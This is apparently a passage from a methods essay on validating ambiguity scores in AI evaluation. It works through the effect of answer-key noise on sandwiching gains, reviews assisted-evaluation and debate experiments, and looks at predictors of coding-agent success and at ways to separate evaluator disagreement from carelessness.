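
Suppose each question has two possible answers and someone flips 20% of the labels at random. The key then marks 80% of correct verdicts as correct and 80% of incorrect verdicts as incorrect, so $q_0 = q_1 = 0.8$ and $m = 0.6a + 0.2$.

| | True value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted accuracy | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Assisted accuracy | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Expert accuracy | 0.90 | 0.74 |
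| Accuracy of a perfect evaluator | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Sandwiching gain | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Gap recovered, with experts as the ceiling | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gap recovered, with the ceiling fixed at 1.00 | 0.375 | 0.20 |

The measured gain falls from 15 points to 9, although the evaluators are as accurate as before. More generally, flipping a share $e$ of the labels multiplies every difference in measured accuracy by $1 - 2e$. The gain and the gap to the experts both shrink by that factor, so the share of the gap recovered stays at one half.

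That protection disappears if the researcher uses perfect accuracy (1.00) as the ceiling, because even a perfect evaluator would match this key only 80% of the time. The ratio then falls from 0.15/0.40 = 0.375 to 0.09/0.44, or about 0.20. The same thing happens if the "experts" in the comparison wrote the key, since they will agree with their own mistakes and score close to 1.00.

If a researcher sorts tasks by ambiguity and finds that assistance helps less on the ambiguous ones, the reason may be that their answer key is less accurate. Measuring expert accuracy separately in each group helps to check this, because errors in the key lower the experts' scores too, whereas a misunderstanding that only the non-experts share does not. The researcher will also need more data to detect a smaller gain. With separate groups of assisted and unassisted verdicts, reliably detecting a rise in accuracy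 from 0.56 to 0.65 takes about three times as many verdicts as detecting one from 0.60 to 0.75.

These results assume that:

- every question has two options, exactly one of which is correct;
- labels are equally likely to be flipped whichever option is correct;
- the flips have nothing to do with how anyone answers, with or without help;
- the experts in the comparison did not write the key.

Label noise reduces the gain slightly less when there are four options. If the key's errors and the evaluators' wrong answers are spread evenly over the incorrect options, 20% label noise reduces the gain from 15 points to 11.

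For ambiguous tasks, the most doubtful assumption is that exactly one answer is correct. Lee and colleagues assume that human graders either don't disagree or have an agreed way to settle their disagreements. If two readings are equally reasonable, the people who write the answer key choose which one counts. This choice isn't a random error, and it makes anyone who holds the other reading look less accurate than they are.

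### When the errors are not random

Suppose the key is wrong on 20% of questions because its authors misread them, and the assistant misreads them the same way. Unassisted evaluators again have a true accuracy of 60% and a measured accuracy of 56%. With help, they get 75% of the correctly keyed questions right. On the incorrectly keyed questions, the assistant persuades 75% of evaluators to give the wrong answer, which the key marks as correct.

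Their measured accuracy rises 19 points to 75%. But their true accuracy is $0.8 \times 75 + 0.2 \times 25 = 65\%$, a gain of only 5 points.

If the assistant reads the miskeyed questions correctly and persuades 95% of evaluators, the true gain is 19 points but the measured gain is 5, because the key marks correct answers to those questions as wrong. Ambiguous wording makes both situations more likely than random errors would, because the people who write the key, the evaluators and the assistants may all favour the same popular reading.

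*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) gives a real example from a task in which systems decide which meaning a word has in a sentence. Correcting the test labels raised the scores of leading language models by ten points, but those of older systems by barely one (the figure for the older systems covers only one step of the correction). Random errors should have lowered both groups' scores by similar amounts. But the older systems had learned from training data that also contained wrong labels, so they may have gained points by repeating mistakes in the test. After the researchers corrected the training labels, the older systems improved by several points.

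*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that the best performer on a test with faulty labels is guaranteed to be the best on a correct test only if errors are equally common for every item and every label, and correct labels remain the most common. In one example with unevenly distributed errors in 42% of labels, the classifier that did best on the faulty test was 18% less accurate than the best one available.

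Adjusting the scores for a known error rate doesn't necessarily fix this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when researchers correct two models' scores with the same estimate of the grader's reliability. The paper measures reliability as $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, the number that multiplies $a$ in the formula above (0.6 in the worked example). For biology questions graded by Mistral Large, it was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models gave high confidence that the less accurate one was better.

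A sandwiching study could make the same mistake by estimating the key's error rates once and applying them to both assisted and unassisted verdicts. If the assistant and the key share some misreadings, those rates will differ between the two conditions. The researcher should therefore have independent experts check a sample from each.

### Gains on questions with clear answers

Most of the evidence on assisted non-experts comes from questions that researchers deliberately made clear. The table shows the results of three sets of experiments.

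| Experiment | What made the questions clear | Accuracy without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | Multiple choice with an answer key | 57.2%, 75.4% |
| Bowman and colleagues, questions about a story | Multiple choice with an answer key | 48.6%, 76.8% |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | One correct and one incorrect option | 55%, 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 2 | Experts checked the questions and answers | 73%, 73–74% |
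| Carro and colleagues, debate | One true and one false statement | 41.3%, 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | One true and one false statement | 51.3%, 48.8% |

Even on these questions, the results range from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 28, so a small gain on an ambiguous task would not show that ambiguity made the gain small. To test that, a researcher would need to give similar people the same kind of help on clear tasks of similar difficulty.

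In the story experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a text that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Expert accuracy is 93.5% according to published estimates, so the 28-point gain from assistance closed about 63% of the gap between unassisted participants and experts. Only five people took part in each experiment, and the researchers excluded the best performer from each because that person did better alone than the model did. The remaining four answered 100 questions with help and a different 100 without it.

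In their notes, participants said the model was more useful for factual questions than for questions of interpretation, such as what the story's message was. One wrote that the more open a question was to interpretation, the more the model seemed to invent things or rely on weak details in the text. These notes are the closest thing to direct evidence about ambiguity, and they support the prediction that assistance helps less on ambiguous tasks, but nobody measured the gains separately for the two kinds of question. Raters who haven't seen the results could still score the original questions for ambiguity, and the researchers could then compare how much assistance helped on the more and less ambiguous ones.

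Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed data from the exam experiment and found that participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suggest that people may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. Harder questions could also have led to longer conversations. Deferring would be a poor defence against a model that had misread the question.

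Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own. In Study 1, 192 people each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could talk to GPT-3.5, which had answered 75% of the questions correctly when asked directly. Talking to it raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its original answers.

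Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They finished at 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement was not significantly larger. They did better on questions where the model's original answer was wrong. This analysis was exploratory, but the result is mildly encouraging for ambiguous tasks, where an evaluator may need to see arguments for an interpretation the assistant didn't choose.

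In Study 2, 106 freelancers received 48 questions, GPT-4's answer to each, and about 20 minutes per question for online research. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. This group scored 73% and the other group 74%, so the suggestions did not help. Because both groups saw GPT-4's answers, this comparison tests only the suggestions, not AI help as a whole.

A separate group of ten people, who did their research without AI help, also scored 73%. But their scores varied so much that the true average for such a group could plausibly be eight or nine points higher or lower.

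Ambiguity is unlikely to explain these disappointing results. In Study 1, a parser confirmed which Lojban sentences were grammatical. In Study 2, experts verified the answers. They also checked that the law and surgery questions still had a clear correct answer after the researchers reworded them. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." One option used a verb for weeping and the other a verb for crying out. "Cry" can mean either, but the funeral makes weeping the natural reading.

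The quality of the help is a more likely explanation. Experts who reviewed the suggestions for questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only about 40% would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Participants also became more confident in the AI's answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong. Someone who has accepted an assistant's reading of an ambiguous task might similarly look for support for that reading, though the study did not test this.

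*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) went further in excluding ambiguity. In its experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Each debater had to argue consistently with a broad position, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed.

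The researchers added this rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise interpret the two statements as meaning the same thing. The rule was sensible for testing whether debate corrects false beliefs, but it also removed one way ambiguity could ruin a debate. Other debate researchers have removed ambiguous questions altogether.

### When only the user knows what the task means

Zhou and colleagues studied the opposite kind of task, one-line website requests that deliberately left out nearly all of the hidden requirements.

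Zhou and colleagues' system breaks the request into a tree of smaller decisions. At each branch, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also reply "don't care" or "don't know". The system adds each answer to a summary of the user's preferences, revises the remaining questions and then writes the requirements document. The researchers compared it with free conversation and with coding tools that asked no questions.

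The published overall scores are hard to reconcile with the scores for the five parts of the document. With GPT-5, for example, the overall score is 17 points higher with structured questions than with free conversation, but no part improved by more than 13 points. The table therefore gives a simple average of the five part scores instead of the published overall scores.

| Model | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Structured questions |
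|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 56.9% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 40.3% | 52.8% |

By this measure, structured questions met about 10, 6 and 13 percentage points more of the hidden requirements than free conversation. The paper's headline improvement of 54% is a relative increase in Gemini's overall score, from 0.359 to 0.554. The simple averages give a relative increase of 31%. With Claude and Gemini, free conversation did worse than the coding tools that asked no questions, so letting users talk was not enough to resolve the ambiguity.

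The scores for each part also weakly support the prediction that assistance helps more when there is more ambiguity to resolve. Averaged over the three models, structured questions improved the product overview by about 3 points and the section on user experience design by about 13. A model can guess much of the overview from "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", but little of the design the user has in mind. However, nobody rated the parts for ambiguity beforehand, and the design section also had the lowest scores under free conversation, which left more room for improvement.

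The users in these comparisons were language models that had been given the hidden requirements. Zhou and colleagues also hired one non-expert, who was given the requirements too, to work through ten cases. The documents again matched the requirements better as the person answered more questions.

This makes the task quite different from ordinary sandwiching. Zhou and colleagues' users may not know how to build a website, but they can recognise what they want among the options. Like the simulated user in *LHAW*, they have knowledge that a non-expert judging someone else's request may lack.

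## Is it ambiguity or general difficulty that predicts the outcome?

Suppose a researcher has 200 tasks. Half are short and half are long, judged by how much work they take. Raters call 20 of the short tasks and 80 of the long ones ambiguous. Evaluators disagree on 10% of pairs of verdicts for short tasks and 40% for long tasks, whether or not raters called the task ambiguous.

| | Rated clear | Rated ambiguous |
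|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 80 tasks, 10% disagreement | 20 tasks, 10% disagreement |
| Long tasks | 20 tasks, 40% disagreement | 80 tasks, 40% disagreement |
| All tasks | 16% disagreement | 34% disagreement |

Over all 200 tasks, evaluators disagree about twice as often on those rated ambiguous as on the rest, so the rating has predictive validity. But once task length is known, the rating doesn't improve the prediction of disagreement, so its incremental validity over length is zero.

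Whether this matters depends on what the rating is for. A researcher could use either the rating or the length to decide which outputs need a second evaluator, and length is probably easier to measure. But rewriting the 100 ambiguous tasks to make evaluators agree would waste a lot of effort, because ambiguity doesn't cause their disagreement in this example.

Confounding can also hide a real effect. In the SWE-bench ratings described earlier, underspecified Python issues had shorter descriptions than clear ones. If issues with short descriptions also tend to need small fixes, the ambiguous issues will look easier than they would in a comparison with clear issues that need fixes of the same size.

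If ambiguity makes AI agents fail, a researcher who controls for the failure rate will remove part of the effect they are looking for. Even controlling for the time a skilled person needs could remove some of it, because the person may spend part of that time working out what the task means.

No study appears to have compared ambiguity with general difficulty as predictors of evaluator disagreement. Several have examined the related question of whether a task's wording predicts an agent's success once other facts about the task are known.

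### Wording and size in 45,769 coding tasks

The largest test, in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026), used 45,769 coding tasks from 1,553 software repositories. One agent, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, had attempted each task 4.8 times on average. It succeeded every time on 49.8% of tasks, never on 32.5%, and sometimes on the other 17.7%.

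They described each task with 54 features in three groups:

- 13 describe the reference solution, such as how many lines it deletes and how many separate places it edits.
- 14 describe the repository, such as its number of files and folders.
- 27 describe the prompt, including its length, its chains of "and" and "or", and its pronouns that could refer to more than one thing.

They then trained a model made of many decision trees on 80% of the tasks and tested it on the rest. The AUC here is the chance that the model ranks a task the agent solved at least once above one the agent never solved.

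| Features in the model | AUC | Variance in pass rate explained |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.599 | 2.5% |
| Repository | 0.839 | 35.0% |
| Repository and prompt | 0.839 | 36.1% |
| Solution | 0.846 | 37.5% |
| Solution and repository | 0.861 | 40.1% |
| All three | 0.863 | 40.6% |

The prompt features add 0.002 in AUC and half a percentage point of explained variance, which is the difference between the last two rows. They also add almost nothing to the repository features, which, unlike a reference solution, are available when a new request comes in.

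The repository features may look stronger than they are. Al-Haque and Johnson split their data by task, with about 29 tasks per repository, so most test tasks probably came from repositories that were also in the training data. A repository's size and folder structure could identify it, and the model could then base its predictions on how often the agent succeeds there. That would leave less for the prompt features to add, though it wouldn't explain why they predict so poorly on their own.

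*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing only on repositories its model had not seen. Eight simple features of the issue text, such as its length and whether it contained an error message, gave an AUC of 0.56 to 0.57.

Their data also rule out the explanation that such figures are low because success is mostly luck. Across 147,002 attempts by four combinations of model and agent software, the intraclass correlation was between 0.71 and 0.82. (It would be 1 if every attempt at a task had the same result.) When they predicted an attempt's result from the success rate of other attempts at the same task, the AUC was 0.97. Tasks also kept much of their order of difficulty when the agent software changed, with a rank correlation of 0.67 over 7,102 shared tasks. So tasks differ in a stable way that simple counts of words and grammar mostly don't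 capture.

But stable failure doesn't show that a task is hard in the ordinary sense, because a model that always misinterprets the task in the same way will also fail every time.

### Do prompt features matter more for middling tasks?

Al-Haque and Johnson found that wording seemed to matter more for tasks whose predicted chance of success was close to average. They used SHAP, a method that splits each prediction into an average plus a contribution from every feature. Over the whole test set, no prompt feature ranked higher than 16th. But for 575 tasks, the predicted chance of success was within five percentage points of the 68.5% average. At least one prompt feature was among the five largest contributors for 70.3% of these tasks, compared with 26.8% of the tasks with the highest predictions and 6.8% of those with the lowest.

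The way the tasks were selected could explain much of this. A prediction is close to the average only if the features' contributions are small or cancel out. Usually only solution and repository features contribute enough to push a prediction far from the average, so selecting tasks with near-average predictions tends to favor those where these features contribute little. A prompt feature can then reach the top five without contributing more than it does in other tasks.

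In one of these tasks, for example, the density of prepositional phrases contributed 0.20 on the model's log-odds scale, the second-largest contribution. The number of deleted lines contributed 0.41 on average across all tasks.

The 70.3% is also less impressive than it sounds, because half of the 54 features describe the prompt, and a random ranking would put at least one prompt feature in the top five 97% of the time. Even among the middling tasks, the largest prompt contribution was typically only 40% of the largest contribution from the other two groups.

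A better test would pick out the middling tasks using only the solution and repository features, then check whether adding the prompt features improves predictions for them. The published comparison of feature groups covers only the test set as a whole. Also, a middling task is one for which the model's prediction is close to what it would be without any information, which is not necessarily one that the agent sometimes solves.

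### Grammar is a poor measure of ambiguity

The prompt features count grammatical conditions that can make a sentence ambiguous, and Al-Haque and Johnson acknowledge that these conditions are not the same as people reading the sentence differently. In the pronoun study described earlier, for example, all 13 readers agreed on what an "it" referred to, even though it had at least two possible referents.

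They call these conditions necessary but not sufficient for harmful ambiguity. But they also point out that a grammatically simple sentence can have two readings that lead to different code, so the conditions aren't necessary either.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes a good example of a simple but unhelpful request. One issue from METR's own codebase reads, "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." The sentence has no pronouns, conjunctions or prepositions, but it doesn't explain how to reweight the runs. A maintainer of the code fixed the issue in 20 minutes. A contractor took 113 minutes and earned a quarter of the marks, and three AI models failed all 15 of their attempts. Unfamiliarity with the codebase could explain much of that gap, but a count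 of grammatical features would not flag the issue.

The near-zero result for prompt features is therefore good evidence against using grammar counts to predict success, but much weaker evidence against using ratings that people or models base on the task's possible meanings.

### Ratings from a model that reads the task

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, used ratings of that kind. They started with item response theory, which testing companies use to score exams. It gives each agent an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\beta$, and calculates the chance of success as

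$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Ge and colleagues used agents' past results to estimate each task's difficulty, on a scale where an agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. They had Claude Opus 4.6 rate each task on a list of criteria, and trained a linear model to predict difficulty from the ratings. On SWE-bench Verified tasks left out of training, the AUC was 0.786 with ratings based on the problem statement alone and 0.845 with ratings based on all the material, including the tests, the reference solution and the repository.

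The 0.786 from Ge and colleagues and the 0.599 for grammar counts measure different things. The AUC in the grammar study compares tasks attempted by one agent. Ge and colleagues compare a successful attempt with a failed one, and different agents may have made them, so a predictor can score well just by separating strong agents from weak ones.

Suppose a strong agent solves 80% of tasks and a weak one solves 20% of the same tasks. A predictor that uses no information about the tasks gives all the strong agent's attempts one score and all the weak agent's attempts a lower one. If we draw one success and one failure at random, the success comes from the strong agent and the failure from the weak one $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the time. Both attempts come from the same agent 32% of the time, and these ties count as half. The AUC is therefore $0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80$.

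Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, show this algebraically. Let a successful attempt pair agent $a$ with task $t$ and a failed one pair agent $a'$ with task $t'$, and let $\hat\beta$ be predicted difficulty. Then

$$\text{AUC} = P(\theta_a - \hat\beta_t > \theta_{a'} - \hat\beta_{t'})$$

If the predictor gives every task the same difficulty, the $\hat\beta$ terms cancel and only the agents' abilities remain. In the paper's data from 17 benchmarks, this predictor had an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, although that predictor can't rank tasks within a benchmark by difficulty.

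Ge and colleagues' results therefore need to be compared with a baseline that uses information about the agents but not the tasks. The last column of the table shows a model fitted to all the results, including the ones to be predicted, which gives a practical upper limit on performance.

| Benchmark | No task information | Problem statement | All material | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.845 | 0.945 |
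| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.918 |
| GSO (making code faster) | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.774 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.799 | 0.932 |

On SWE-bench Verified, ratings of the problem statement cover about 30% of the distance from the baseline to the ceiling, and ratings of all the material cover about 56%. On GSO, ratings of the statement are no better than having no task information. Reading the statement is useful on three of the four benchmarks, but much less useful than a reader would expect from the 0.786 alone.

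### How much of that is clarity?

Several of the criteria concern ambiguity, including how clear the task is, whether information is missing, and how clear the correct behaviour is (where the lowest score means "multiple interpretations possible"). These ratings contribute to the 0.786, but so do ratings of how much specialist knowledge and reasoning the task needs, because the model for the problem statement used all 15 ratings that Ge and colleagues had collected about it. The comparison removes whole sources of information rather than single ratings, so it doesn't show how much clarity contributes.

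For their main experiments, Ge and colleagues hand-picked 15 of their 28 ratings for being useful on every benchmark, and they left out all three of those clarity ratings. In the comparison of sources, they instead used the 15 ratings with the largest weights, which could include the clarity ratings. The AUC changed by no more than 0.007 on any benchmark. This suggests, indirectly, that clarity adds little to the other ratings. However, the hand-picked set already included a rating of how specifically the statement describes the error, which overlaps with clarity.

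SWE-bench Verified is also poorly suited to detecting an effect of clarity, because OpenAI removed the tasks that its raters flagged as badly underspecified. If nearly all the remaining tasks are fairly clear, even accurate clarity ratings will vary too little to predict much.

In *DARE*, Lee, Jung and Nam (2026) included many SWE-bench tasks from outside the Verified set. They repeat the warning about AUC and instead report rank correlation, which is 1 when predicted and actual difficulty put tasks in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. They measure difficulty as the share of agents that fail a task. This measure seems fairly stable, since different groups of agents ranked the Verified tasks similarly (0.81 to 0.92).

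One study predicted the difficulty of 2,594 tasks from 151 features, then correlated the contribution of each group of features with the actual failure rates. The correlation was only 0.05 for features of the issue description, such as readability, error messages and steps to reproduce the bug. It was 0.41 for features of the code change and 0.35 for features that measure the gap between the issue and its solution, such as how many names in the solution also appear in the issue.

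The gap between the request and the solution may be closer to underspecification than any count of words in the issue. If a request leaves out what a developer needs to know, the solution should contain a lot that the request doesn't mention. But a large solution will also contain many unmentioned names, even if the request is clear, so the correlation could partly reflect size. Each group's correlation is also calculated separately, so the correlations don't show what the gap adds once the size of the change is known. Nobody can measure the gap until someone has written a solution.

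Pooling different benchmarks can make the text of a task seem less informative than it is. In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) predicted difficulty from task instructions and got a rank correlation of 0.484. Predicting that every task was as hard as its benchmark's average gave 0.465, so the instructions seemed to add almost nothing. When they put each benchmark on its own scale, which removes the differences between benchmarks, the correlation was 0.263 for the instructions and −0.081 for the benchmark averages. The instructions do help predict which tasks within a benchmark are harder, but ambiguity is only one possible reason.

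Ambiguity could also make a task harder than predicted. Krsteski and Meyer describe an issue in the web framework Django that an OpenAI audit flagged because the prompt lacked information. Their model predicted about average difficulty, but agents solved the issue only 9% of the time, which made it 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted. This is only one example, and it comes from an audit of tasks that models often failed, so it doesn't test the idea. Measuring the gap between predicted and actual difficulty also requires running agents on the task first.

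### METR's messiness ratings

The strongest evidence for an effect beyond general difficulty comes from Kwa and colleagues. They asked whether agents do worse on tasks that resemble messy real work, which is often underspecified or lacks clear criteria for success. Two contractors and a researcher marked which of 16 properties each task had, such as a novel situation or a limited resource the agent could use up. A task's messiness score is the number of properties it has. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15.

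To test whether messiness helps predict success beyond task length, they first predicted each task's success rate from how long it takes a human expert, then compared messiness with the difference between the actual and predicted rates. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower relative to the prediction from length, and messiness explained 25% of the variance in those differences.

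Messier tasks also tended to be longer. Because Kwa and colleagues removed the effect of length from the success rates but not from the messiness scores, their method probably understates the effect of messiness. If the correlation between messiness and length were 0.5, a simple linear version of this method would recover only 75% of the true effect. But the human times they used to measure length are noisy, and messiness could pick up some of the difficulty that those times miss.

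A bigger problem is that the researchers chose the properties after seeing agents struggle with messy tasks, and picked ones they thought would matter for AI performance. They say that this makes the properties "somewhat adversarially selected against current models". The raters may have scored every task fairly, but the scale came partly from hindsight. A convincing test would apply the same 16 properties to new tasks and new models.

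The total also mixes ambiguity with unrelated properties. For example, a task that requires real-time coordination can have clear instructions. Without a separate result for underspecification, we can't attribute the 8.1 points to ambiguity.

The penalty may not shrink as models improve. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the cleaner ones. But some misreadings disappeared. In one task, GPT-4o took "the tallest building in the world in 1972" to mean the tallest one completed that year, while the later o1-preview understood it correctly.

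### Success is a different outcome from agreement

All of these studies predict whether an agent succeeds, mostly as measured by automatic tests. A test applies one reading of the task to every attempt, so its results don't reflect disagreement over what the task means. In the earlier example, where evaluators split evenly between the meeting and the report, a test written by someone who wanted the meeting summarized would pass every summary of it. The ambiguity would have no effect on the success rate, even though the evaluators disagreed.

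A task can also be hard to complete but easy to judge. Agents may fail a long, precisely specified coding task nearly every time, and everyone who sees the program crash will agree that it failed. Task size can therefore predict success very well but disagreement poorly, so the coding studies don't show that ambiguity scores add nothing to forecasts of judging difficulty.

Kwa and colleagues also had people grade solutions to a handful of issues from METR's own codebase. Scores from different maintainers of the code correlated at 88% to 91%, while scores from different contractors correlated at only 50% to 60%. The contractors also took 8 minutes per solution, compared with 3.5 for the maintainers. How hard the work was to judge depended heavily on how well the evaluators knew the project, which a task's pass rate cannot measure.

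## How should an ambiguity score be validated?

Having one group of people rate ordinary tasks for ambiguity and another judge the outputs would be fairly straightforward. It would be harder to rule out other explanations for a positive result, such as task length, tired evaluators or choices the researcher made after seeing the data.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two general ways a score can go wrong. It can miss part of what it should measure, as the SWE-bench scale does with issues that contain plenty of information but have two sensible readings. It can also pick up something irrelevant, for example if raters call long instructions ambiguous because they are tiring to read. Messick treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, so a score that works for engineers judging code would need new evidence before anyone used it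 for doctors judging medical advice.

### Collecting the ratings and verdicts

The researcher should first settle the score and the analysis plan, ideally in a dated public document. The plan should specify how to combine the raters' answers. In the SWE-bench data, the share of tasks counted as underspecified ranges from 4% to 38% depending on that choice alone, so a researcher who made it after seeing the verdicts could pick a method because it made the score look predictive.

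One group should rate the instructions and another should evaluate the outputs. A rater who has looked for a second reading of "the summary" may later accept a summary of either of two documents, which would hide the disagreement that the score is supposed to predict. But both groups should come from the same population, because colleagues who all know which team "the team" refers to will disagree less than strangers.

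The tasks should cover the full range of scores. Highly ambiguous tasks can be rare, so it makes sense to include extra ones and then weight the results back to the original proportions. Without the weighting, a sample with many extreme tasks makes the correlation between the scores and judging difficulty look stronger than it would be in ordinary use.

Each task needs several outputs, preferably from more than one model, because a model that strongly defaults to one reading of the task will only produce outputs that follow it. The outputs should also vary in quality. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), a study of doctors who graded AI answers to health questions, found the most disagreement over answers of middling quality. That pattern is partly true by definition, since graders don't disagree about an answer they all pass, but uniformly excellent or terrible outputs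 would still make every task look clear.

Each output also needs several evaluators. Suppose people are evenly divided between two readings of a task. Two evaluators will share a reading half the time, and the task will then look clear no matter how many outputs they judge. With three evaluators, the chance that all share a reading is 25%, and with six it is 3%.

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found a similar limit when language models score other models. Some judges consistently favour particular systems, and adding test questions doesn't average that out. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, a single judge from a panel of six current models could not reach a reliability of 0.8 with any number of questions. Five judges could reach it with 30 questions, each judged three times. An ambiguity study measures the differences between evaluators instead of trying to remove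 them, but more outputs still can't make up for too few evaluators.

If both people and models will evaluate outputs, the score needs a separate test for each. *Rating the Raters* (2026) warns that a rating scale validated with human raters may not be valid when language models use it.

Finally, the evaluators should judge some outputs twice, a few weeks apart. The researcher should also set aside tasks for a final test. Setting aside whole sources, such as every task from one company, is safer because tasks from the same source often share quirks that can make a prediction formula look more accurate than it is.

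A modest version might use 120 tasks, 40 for fitting the prediction formula and 80 for the final test. With four outputs per task and six evaluators, that makes 2,880 verdicts, plus 576 if the evaluators repeat a fifth of them. At five minutes a verdict, each evaluator would work for 48 hours, including the repeats.

One drawback is that an evaluator may not realise that the instruction allowed a summary of the report until they see one. Randomising the order of the outputs and separately analysing each evaluator's first verdict on each task would show whether this matters.

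The same tasks can test the other two hypotheses. Measuring output variability adds little work, because it only takes extra runs that nobody has to grade. To measure the sandwiching gain, researchers would need a group of non-experts, half of them working with an assistant. They would have to check expert accuracy separately at each ambiguity level, because errors in the answer key also shrink the gain.

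### Separating different readings from carelessness

When every evaluator judges every output, a statistical model can divide the variation in their verdicts into parts. Let $Y_{toer}$ be the verdict that evaluator $e$ gives to output $o$ of task $t$ on occasion $r$:

$$Y_{toer} = \mu + T_t + O_{o(t)} + E_e + (TE)_{te} + (OE)_{o(t)e} + \varepsilon_{toer}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and each of the other terms has its own variance.

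| Term | What makes it large |
|---|---|
| Task, $T$ | Models do well on some tasks and badly on others |
| Output, $O$ | Some attempts at the same task are better than others |
| Evaluator, $E$ | Some evaluators are stricter than others on everything |
| Task × evaluator, $TE$ | Some evaluators pass all the outputs for a task and others fail them all |
| Output × evaluator, $OE$ | Evaluators prefer different outputs for the same task |
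| Repeat error, $\varepsilon$ | An evaluator gives the same output a different verdict the second time |

When evaluators interpret a task differently, either of the two interaction terms can increase. If the model always summarises the meeting, evaluators who wanted the report will fail every output, which increases the task × evaluator term. If it sometimes summarises the meeting and sometimes the report, each group of evaluators will pass the outputs that the other group fails, which increases the output × evaluator term. Carelessness mostly increases repeat error. If the score measures ambiguity, the interaction terms should therefore be larger for high-scoring tasks, while repeat error should change much less.

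Without repeated verdicts, the last two terms can't be separated. Anand collected three verdicts from each judge for this reason. The HealthBench study attributes 2.4% of the variance in verdicts to differences between doctors, 15.8% to the grading criteria and the remaining 81.8% to the individual case. That remainder could be mostly real differences of opinion or mostly slips, and the only way to find out would be to collect repeated verdicts from the same doctors.

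For pass-or-fail verdicts, the same calculation is simpler: subtract the rate at which evaluators disagree with themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other. In an earlier example, the readings split 90–10 and evaluators made mistakes 10% of the time, so two evaluators disagreed on about 30% of outputs. The same evaluator judging twice would disagree with herself on $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$. The difference of about 12 points comes from different readings. On a clear task, both figures would be 18% and the difference would be zero. This difference is a better outcome for the study than raw disagreement.

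Stable disagreement can have other causes, though. For example, one evaluator may always dislike long answers. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), much of the disagreement between annotators came from stable personal tendencies rather than from ambiguous items. To find out whether evaluators read a task differently, the researcher can ask each of them to write one sentence on what they think it required.

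Evaluators can also explain their verdicts and check the explanations later. *VariErr NLI* (2024) did this with 500 items from the natural language inference task described earlier. Annotators reviewed their own explanations and one another's, and rejected some as mistakes. An average of 1.5 different labels per item remained after the annotators' own review, and 1.28 after their peers' review. So a good deal of the apparent variation remained after the mistakes were removed.

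### How repeated verdicts can mislead

The researcher should choose at random which verdicts to repeat. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored texts for subjectivity and later rescored some of them. One annotator's first and second scores correlated at 0.58 and the other's at 0.42, yet the two annotators' second-round scores correlated at 0.68. If each score were a stable opinion plus random error of the same size in both rounds, the correlation between the two annotators could not exceed $\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42} \approx 0.49$.

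The likely explanation is that the repeated texts came from three bands of initial disagreement, including one where the annotators had differed by more than 50 points. Unusually large differences tend to involve large errors, which mostly don't happen again. Choosing texts this way makes the annotators look less consistent than they are.

The consistency of model evaluators is also easy to overestimate. When Anand first repeated the verdicts, 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the service returned stored answers instead of running the models again.

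Having a model grade the same work repeatedly with the same instructions also measures only the randomness in its answers. As *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out, this doesn't show how much the verdict would change with differently worded instructions. Measuring that requires several paraphrases of the instructions, and three are too few for a precise estimate.

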